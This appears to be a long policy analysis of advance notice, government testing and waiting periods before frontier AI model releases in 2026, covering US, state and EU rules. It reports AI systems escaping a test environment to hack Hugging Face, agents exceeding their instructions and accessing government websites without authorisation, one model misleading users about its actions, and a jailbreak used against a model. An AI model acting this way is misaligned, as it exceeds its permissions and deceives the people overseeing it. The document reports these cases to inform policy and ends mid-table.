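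The case for 90 days depends on what officials want to do with the model. A month is probably enough to measure how dangerous it is. Fixing the flaws the model finds takes longer, as the slow patching during Project Glasswing showed. The extra two months would therefore matter if officials also wanted to protect networks before the release.

If 30 days of access delays nothing, as Sacks argues, the government must be testing while the company finishes its own work. This gives officials useful information but gives nobody extra time to prepare.

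### The testing agreements

Agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 already gave the government access to their major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The companies signed them with CAISI, the part of NIST then called the US AI Safety Institute. That year the Commerce Department also proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report regularly on their training and safety tests. It never finalised the rule, and Trump revoked the executive order it was based on in January 2025.

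On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements to fit the administration's priorities, so all five major US developers were now taking part, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

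According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI's testers versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that they can assess its underlying capabilities. The testers can work in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can join them. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, so officials sometimes know about powerful models that the public has not heard of.

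The announcement doesn't mention a minimum period of access or any duty to delay a release. If CAISI finds a problem, the result is supposed to be "voluntary product improvements". This can still do a lot of good, since a company that learns of a flaw in its safeguards has good reason to fix it before launch. But a developer could participate fully and still release its model whenever it liked.

CAISI had at least shared some information on models' abilities with the public. In June, Gizmodo reported that a White House directive had weakened the unit, in the same week that Anthropic released Fable 5. With the NSA in charge of the classified benchmark, outsiders were even less likely to learn what the government knew.

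### Three days of Fable 5

The first big test of the government's approach came before the new scheme was ready. In the weeks before it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Together with Anthropic's staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. Officials therefore had some form of advance access to the model or its safeguards.

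At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not otherwise be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, their best tool for securing critical software.

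The government used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order saying that nothing in its section on new models authorised mandatory licensing. The letter did not directly contradict the order, because the Commerce Department was relying on a different power, but the order's assurance protected companies less than it had seemed to.

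The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak, which was essentially a request for Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws in it. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The law firm Steptoe gives a slightly more worrying account, in which the model also showed how a flaw could be exploited in one case.

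Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the jailbreak had apparently come from Amazon, and called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argued that export controls were a poor fit because they normally target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, and are not meant for cutting off a whole class of users from a service already running.

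Some observers suspected the order was revenge, since Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, according to Lawfare. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Steptoe, couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking in general and were not only retaliating against Anthropic.

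The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI had tested a new safety filter, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own systems, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government. The last condition should give officials some notice of later Claude models, but coordination could range from a phone call to a month of tests.

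The episode suggests that private early access is a poor substitute for public warning. Officials had taken part in weeks of testing but acted only once the model was in general use. Customers got no notice of the shutdown. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted that power to come from a law with clear and transparent procedures.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

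OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities in advance. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

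OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit applied to all three versions, including Luna, which OpenAI had designed to be fast and cheap. Even the strongest version, Sol, was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

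In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. OpenAI accepted it as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable procedure. Sam Altman used the words "Bad news" when he announced it on social media.

On 8 July, 12 days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. This is a rare case where a finished model was publicly known and its general release waited for someone other than its developer. The wait was not a warning window, because OpenAI gave the timing only as "the coming weeks", the same phrase Anthropic had used for Fable 5, and nobody published how long the government would take or what it was checking.

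It is hard to say how voluntary the delay was. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's model, so the request carried an implicit threat. The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, but the inference is reasonable, since a company in OpenAI's position would have taken a big risk by refusing. The threat may have done more to make OpenAI wait than anything in the executive order, and neither companies nor anyone else can tell from such a threat how long the next wait will be.

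### The secret framework

The administration finished the voluntary scheme by its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies on 4 August, but did not intend to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would see the details, and the order didn't require publication. It was also unclear who the "trusted partners" were and whether they could include foreign governments.

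On 9 September, 28 organisations from left and right, including the Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), the groups accepted that the government might have good reasons to keep some parts secret. But they wanted to see the standards and procedures, because Congress was working on its own rules for frontier AI and because a framework that only the largest companies had read would favour them.

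Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the briefings. Nvidia, which champions open models, did attend. The omission is odd from a safety point of view because an early check is most useful before a developer publishes a model's weights, and many of the developers who publish weights hadn't seen the rules for getting a check.

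There is a fair argument for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might give attackers ideas. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know whether the review has a minimum length, or what happens if a model fails. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

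OpenAI's Astra was an obvious candidate for the finished scheme. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would ask government agencies to test the model. If they got it only after that, they had at most 28 days before general release. The order counts back from the limited release, so by that measure they could have had even less time. Google's agreement with CAISI also gave officials a way to test Gemini 4 early, but did not specify how early.

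### The September accord

On 29 September the White House turned to what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". Six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of checks they agreed to:

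1. Controls during training and deployment to track whether models behave as intended in areas such as hacking and biology.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. Outside auditors who check them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that reads the audits and makes the company fix problems.

None of the four is a promise to tell anyone about a release or to wait before making one. The accord has no formal enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a step away from the June order and towards lighter regulation.

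The accord could still help indirectly. A board committee that regularly reads outside audits would be harder to leave uninformed about a dangerous model than OpenAI's directors apparently were about ChatGPT. The companies also accepted some deadlines, which make their progress easier to check. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The board committees only "will aim" to meet by 31 January.

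### A standards body as the reviewer

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has instead proposed giving a standards body up to 30 days to review a frontier model before its release. A specialist body could apply the same tests to every company and learn from each review. That would be an improvement on what happened in June, when one developer lost its model over a jailbreak and another had to negotiate its launch with two White House offices.

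One objection is that enforcement is weak. If participation is voluntary, a company can leave as soon as a review threatens an important launch, and an unenforceable review is least useful against the developers who take the biggest risks. The reviewing body would need the legal power to delay a release, or a penalty that companies care about, such as losing government contracts.

Conflicts of interest are another problem. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them, have worked there, or hope to. If the companies also funded the body, it would depend on the firms whose products it could delay. Established developers might even welcome strict tests that a smaller rival couldn't afford to pass.

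Giving the job to the government avoids some of this but makes political misuse more likely. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said he would watch for attempts to use testing to pressure companies into changing their products to suit the president. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology supported voluntary testing but also worried about arbitrary punishment. Conner gives the example of a president who secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did under a secret framework. The Center for American Progress still wants the president to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

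CAISI also has a limited staff. If several companies submitted models in the same month, it would have to rush the tests or delay releases for reasons unrelated to danger. Sacks's idea of reviewing only models with a big jump in ability would reduce the work, but someone would first have to decide which models qualified.

Hassabis's proposal has the same weakness as the order because it sets a maximum length for the review but no minimum. A review of "up to 30 days" could take a single afternoon, and the public would not know when it began. Requiring "at least 30 days" and publishing the start date and the kind of danger under review would give hospitals a predictable period in which to prepare, without revealing how the model works.

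## What notice the law requires in California, New York and the European Union

The White House scheme is voluntary, but California and the European Union already have binding laws for frontier developers, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws all require companies to disclose risks, but they don't require a company to announce a release in advance and then wait. A company can therefore publish its safety report and release the model to customers at the same time.

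### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, so a company that publishes the report at the moment of release has complied. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

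The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For hacking, the definition covers only attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helps a human criminal plan a cyberattack on a hospital may therefore fall outside it, although such help was a large part of the worry about Mythos Preview and Astra.

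SB 53 settles two arguments from 2025. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, so Google could no longer delay a frontier model's report by calling a public release experimental. It also defines "frontier" by computing power, so a company can't exclude a model by pointing out that it has a better one. Outsiders will struggle to check whether a model qualifies, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they used.

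Limited releases also count as deployment, unless their main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for several weeks before its system card came out. If they were mainly testing the model, Anthropic did not have to publish anything until it deployed the model more widely. If they were mainly using it to find flaws in their own software, the report was arguably late. The law gives no test for telling these purposes apart, and a company that uses a new model to find flaws in its software is also testing the model.

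Internal use does not count as deployment under California's law. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments to the bill removed a requirement to make such assessments public and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

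Companies must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

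The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined.

California's most promising provision for advance warning requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If OpenAI's framework promised to announce every High model 30 days before release, and OpenAI released one only 10 days after announcing it, California could fine the company. But a company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently drop the promise, release the model the same day and publish the change weeks later.

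### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that rules written too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims.

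A year after the law passed, the study still treated some basic choices as open, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It called on California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

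There are no official incident totals yet, because the Office of Emergency Services has to produce annual anonymised reports only from 1 January 2027. Anyone can, however, check the date of a system card. OpenAI published the one for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of release, as SB 53 requires, but it had done the same for ChatGPT agent before the law existed, so the law may not be the reason.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. That month he also ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that one proposal was for critical safety incidents to include loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

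The expert panel's recommendations, published on 18 November, would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The panel also wants incidents reported within 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Independent tests might delay some launches, but neither article mentions a minimum period between announcing a model and releasing it, and a shutdown order would come too late for anyone who needed time to prepare.

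### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's SB 53, including the words "before, or concurrently with".

New York's law is stricter in some ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. They must send their summaries on internal use to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office can also make rules and may consider further "reporting or publication requirements", so it might demand earlier reports. It probably could not make a company hold a model back, because the examples in the law are all about sharing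 information.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reported. It is the first state to require independent safety audits. The bill that the Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also let companies publish their reports at the moment of deployment. From 2028, it would require companies to hire an auditor every year who has no financial ties to them and whose payment doesn't depend on the result. An auditor might catch a company that repeatedly published its reports late, but possibly not until a year afterwards.

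### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Even small differences like this have often held up legislation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS.

Under Article 52 of the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing long in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model well before its release. But the developer doesn't have to give a release date or wait after notifying before it releases the model. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't have to add a new model before its release.

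The details are in a code of practice from July 2025, which developers can choose to sign. Those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. Signatories publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may get less information than in California.

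These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can demand information, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but not the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
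|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, parts in 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Report on a new model | To the public, by deployment | To the public, by deployment | To the public, by deployment | To the AI Office, by release |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
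| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Minimum public notice before release | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |

The source for the Illinois fines is Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California, New York and Illinois set a shorter, 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that threaten lives.

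### Laws that make companies wait

Older US laws on chemicals and mergers require companies to give notice and then wait a set period before acting, and they fine companies that act early.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The EPA announces the notice publicly, often giving the chemical a generic name to protect trade secrets, and reviews the risks. It can extend the review by up to 90 days. Since a 2016 reform, the company has had to wait for the EPA's decision even if the agency misses its deadline. The company can start early if the EPA finds that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. Violations can bring penalties of nearly $50,000 a day.

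The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually to wait 30 days before completing the deal. If officials ask for more documents, the wait normally ends 30 days after the companies supply them. Companies that combine too early risk fines of about $53,000 a day. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million for doing so.

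Congress designed the merger wait to give government lawyers 30 days to decide whether to challenge a deal, not to warn the public, and the filings are confidential. An AI law would have to make the notice public. Hospitals and banks could then use the wait to secure their networks, even if officials did nothing.

### A hypothetical release, day by day

Suppose the United States applied the merger rules to AI and required a public notice naming the model, the danger and the earliest release date. An imaginary company, Northgate, has a model that is very good at hacking and wants to release it to all customers.

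| Day | Date (2027) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | Northgate's leaders approve the release. The company files its notice and gives government testers the model. It may not release the model before 31 March. |
| 2 | 3 March | The regulator publishes the notice. A hospital starts replacing an old, vulnerable system, which will take six weeks. |
| 11 | 12 March | The testers get past the safeguards, and the model writes a working attack. |
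| 18 | 19 March | The regulator demands more test results and publicly withdraws the 31 March date. |
| 28 | 29 March | Northgate supplies the results, along with a better filter. A new 30-day period begins. |
| 44 | 14 April | The hospital finishes its work. |
| 58 | 28 April | Northgate may release the model. |

The hospital finished two weeks before the release, but only because the testers found a problem that delayed it. Without that delay, the model would have come out two weeks before the old system was gone. Thirty days is too short for a six-week job even if the company waits the full period, so lawmakers would have to decide whose preparations the notice period should cover.

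Northgate might also decide to break the law. If it released the model 20 days early, on day 10, a fine at the merger rate would be about $1.1 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion might accept that fine to beat a rival. At the EU's maximum rate of 3% of revenue, the fine would be $600 million.

Defenders would need an exception to let them use the model before 31 March. A company could exploit this exception by calling a large group of paying customers defenders, so the law would have to limit what these organisations could do with the model, or how many could have it.

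### What should start the clock?

Northgate's waiting period began when it approved the release. If the law had applied only to models that the developer had found dangerous, Northgate could have avoided the wait by testing less thoroughly or by continuing to call the results inconclusive, which they often would be. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models could be avoided in the same way.

In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for offensive cyber weapons. They want governments to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising a weapon that can attack without a human approving each operation. In their basic design, the duty depends on the government's own finding that its review has established who is responsible for the weapon. They concede that a government could avoid the duty by never making the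 finding, and call this the mechanism's "real vulnerability". They would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation itself. Somebody has to approve the weapon's use, so there is a decision to report regardless of what the review concludes.

The scheme would not create a warning window, even for governments, because the committee could receive the notice after an attack had begun and the government would not have to wait. But the argument about the trigger also applies to companies, because they too have to approve a release. Internal use can also have a clear starting point, such as Anthropic's decision to lift the 24-hour block on Mythos Preview. A law could start the notice period at such a decision, even if the company had not yet concluded that the model was dangerous.

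Malik and colleagues also criticise the US practice of briefing Congress on military cyber operations once a quarter. A combined briefing can't reveal in time that any particular operation has been approved. California's quarterly summaries on internal use have much the same limitation.

The rules on incidents show how careful drafting can narrow the gap. In California, a company has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York, it has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. A company in New York therefore can't delay the deadline by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion.

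The chemical and merger laws do not rely on a company's opinion of its own product. A chemical is new if it is not on the EPA's inventory, even if the manufacturer is sure it is harmless. Whether a merger must be reported depends mainly on its value. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the computing power used in training, which already determines which models SB 53 covers. This measure is crude, because a large model can be harmless and a smaller one dangerous. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update SB 53's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

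A law could decide which models to cover by computing power and start the waiting period when the company approves a release. Such a law would produce many notices about harmless models, and hospitals might stop reading them. The regulator could end the waiting period early when outside tests showed that a model was safe, much as the EPA can for chemicals. A company that avoided testing would wait longer.

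### Registries and notice before training

New York will soon have a public register of companies. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The statement is valid for two years unless the information changes, so a developer can release new models during that time without filing again. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar requirement, while California's new registry lists auditors.

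A registry of models would be more useful for advance warning. Gillian Hadfield, one of the experts on Newsom's panel, proposed a national registry of large models in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. If developers had to enter the date when internal use began, officials could see how long a model had been in use, and so could everyone else if the entry were public. A registry would still need a minimum wait between registration and release, since a company could otherwise register a model on the morning of its release.

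Some proposals would apply earlier, starting with training, as the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule would have. The EU already requires developers to notify the Commission before they finish training a planned model if they know it will cross the threshold. California's panel wants independent testing to begin during training and developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

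Notice before training could give officials months to arrange tests and hire specialists. It would also reach them before staff had begun to rely on the model, when a delay would do the company less harm. But it could reveal a company's plans to rivals, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have told a hospital that a very large model was coming, but not that it would be unusually good at breaking into computers.

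## The delays announced in autumn 2026 and the cost of waiting

No law required frontier developers to wait in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their own work that year. They mostly delayed training, which happens well before anyone outside the company can use a model, so these delays were not warning windows. The delays still give some idea of what a developer loses by waiting and how much outsiders hear about it.

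Developers train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In *reinforcement learning*, it practises tasks such as fixing a computer program, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. A pause in either stage delays the release, but outsiders can't tell by how long.

### What OpenAI paused

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It immediately stopped its frontier models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each project before letting it resume.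 It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to deploy.

The public learned of the two-week pause only after it had happened. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company gave no start date. OpenAI first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended.

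OpenAI stopped again in September, after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This time the news came out within about a week, but OpenAI again did not say how long the pause would last.

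On 28 September the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reported that the model had been due in October. In tests it had misled users about its actions more often than earlier versions, and it had gone beyond what they asked. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* called it a cancellation. Both descriptions are partly right, since OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6.

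### What Anthropic delayed

In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had already paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had used the pause to add live monitoring and strengthen the sealed-off environments where models run. Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

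The longer delay became widely known on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks", according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's weights and to work on alignment, and wrote that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

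Amodei's text makes clear that the six-week delay applies to pretraining, but some news stories described it as a delayed release. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, a Bloomberg story, mentions a delayed release near the top and delayed pretraining further down. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, also wrote that Anthropic was holding off releasing its next model.

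The confusion may come from two other decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. These decisions are more relevant to advance warning because they concern deployment. But the article is about training and covers them in one sentence, without model names or dates.

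Investors could have known about the pretraining delay a month earlier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic made this disclosure before the planned start in November, but listed it among the risks to investors.

| Delay | When outsiders heard | End date |
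|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Afterwards | Already over |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | During the delay | None given |
| OpenAI's September training pause | Within about a week of its start | None given |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Shortly before the planned month of release | That version cancelled |
| Anthropic's pauses in some training environments | Afterwards | Already over |
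| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | In the prospectus beforehand, in Amodei's essay during the delay | January at the earliest |

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original schedule. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the winter on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover. Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement but accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is a good reason to believe in the delay, but it doesn't show that the company lost six weeks of progress.

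The announcement's one practical use for a hospital was to rule out a December release of any model Anthropic wouldn't start training until January. Anthropic could still improve and release models it already had, and it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait

Amodei's essay also proposed requiring a developer that builds a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified government agency could extend the period, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

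The delays are meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors, which do the same. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this without people but might be able to soon. Without a wait, each generation could arrive faster than the last. If every generation had to wait 90 days before working on the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day wait, however good the models became at research.

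Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. By the same arithmetic, that would allow 26 generations a year, so it would do little to limit a runaway process. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and he described its voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. If the wait had started that day, its staff could not have used the model in training new ones until 10 March under the 14-day rule, or until some time between 25 April and 25 May under the proposed law.

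Like a warning window, the proposed wait has a known length, but it restricts only one use of a model, so a developer could sell the model to customers from the first day. Other parts of Amodei's plan would go further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. If the law also made the start of each wait public, hospitals would at least learn that a much stronger model existed.

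The exemption for safety work would be hard to enforce. A model that finds mistakes in training software could be making the next model safer, more capable or both. Tech Trenches objects that under Anthropic's own rule, the company decides which kind of work it is doing.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise over time, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

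Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. Models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, so the test for passing the first limit should be whether people can still monitor them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). The two executives added that AI companies alone should not decide how far AI should surpass people.

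To measure capability, they suggested *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. The formal definition is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each word or piece of a word. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the closest thing to an IQ for models, and OpenAI published figures for its own systems although rivals could learn from them.

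Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model better at hacking, increasing the risk to the hospital without any change in the official measure.

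An agreed limit could still help with advance warning. If companies published their progress towards it, outsiders could see a dangerous level approaching. This would require a measure that tracked the danger in question, and a waiting period once a company was ready to go past the limit.

### What six weeks costs

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. How substantial depends on the size of the lead. If a developer waits and its rival does not, the lead shrinks by the length of the wait. Counting a month as 30 days:

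| Lead at the start | Left after a 30-day wait | Left after six weeks | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
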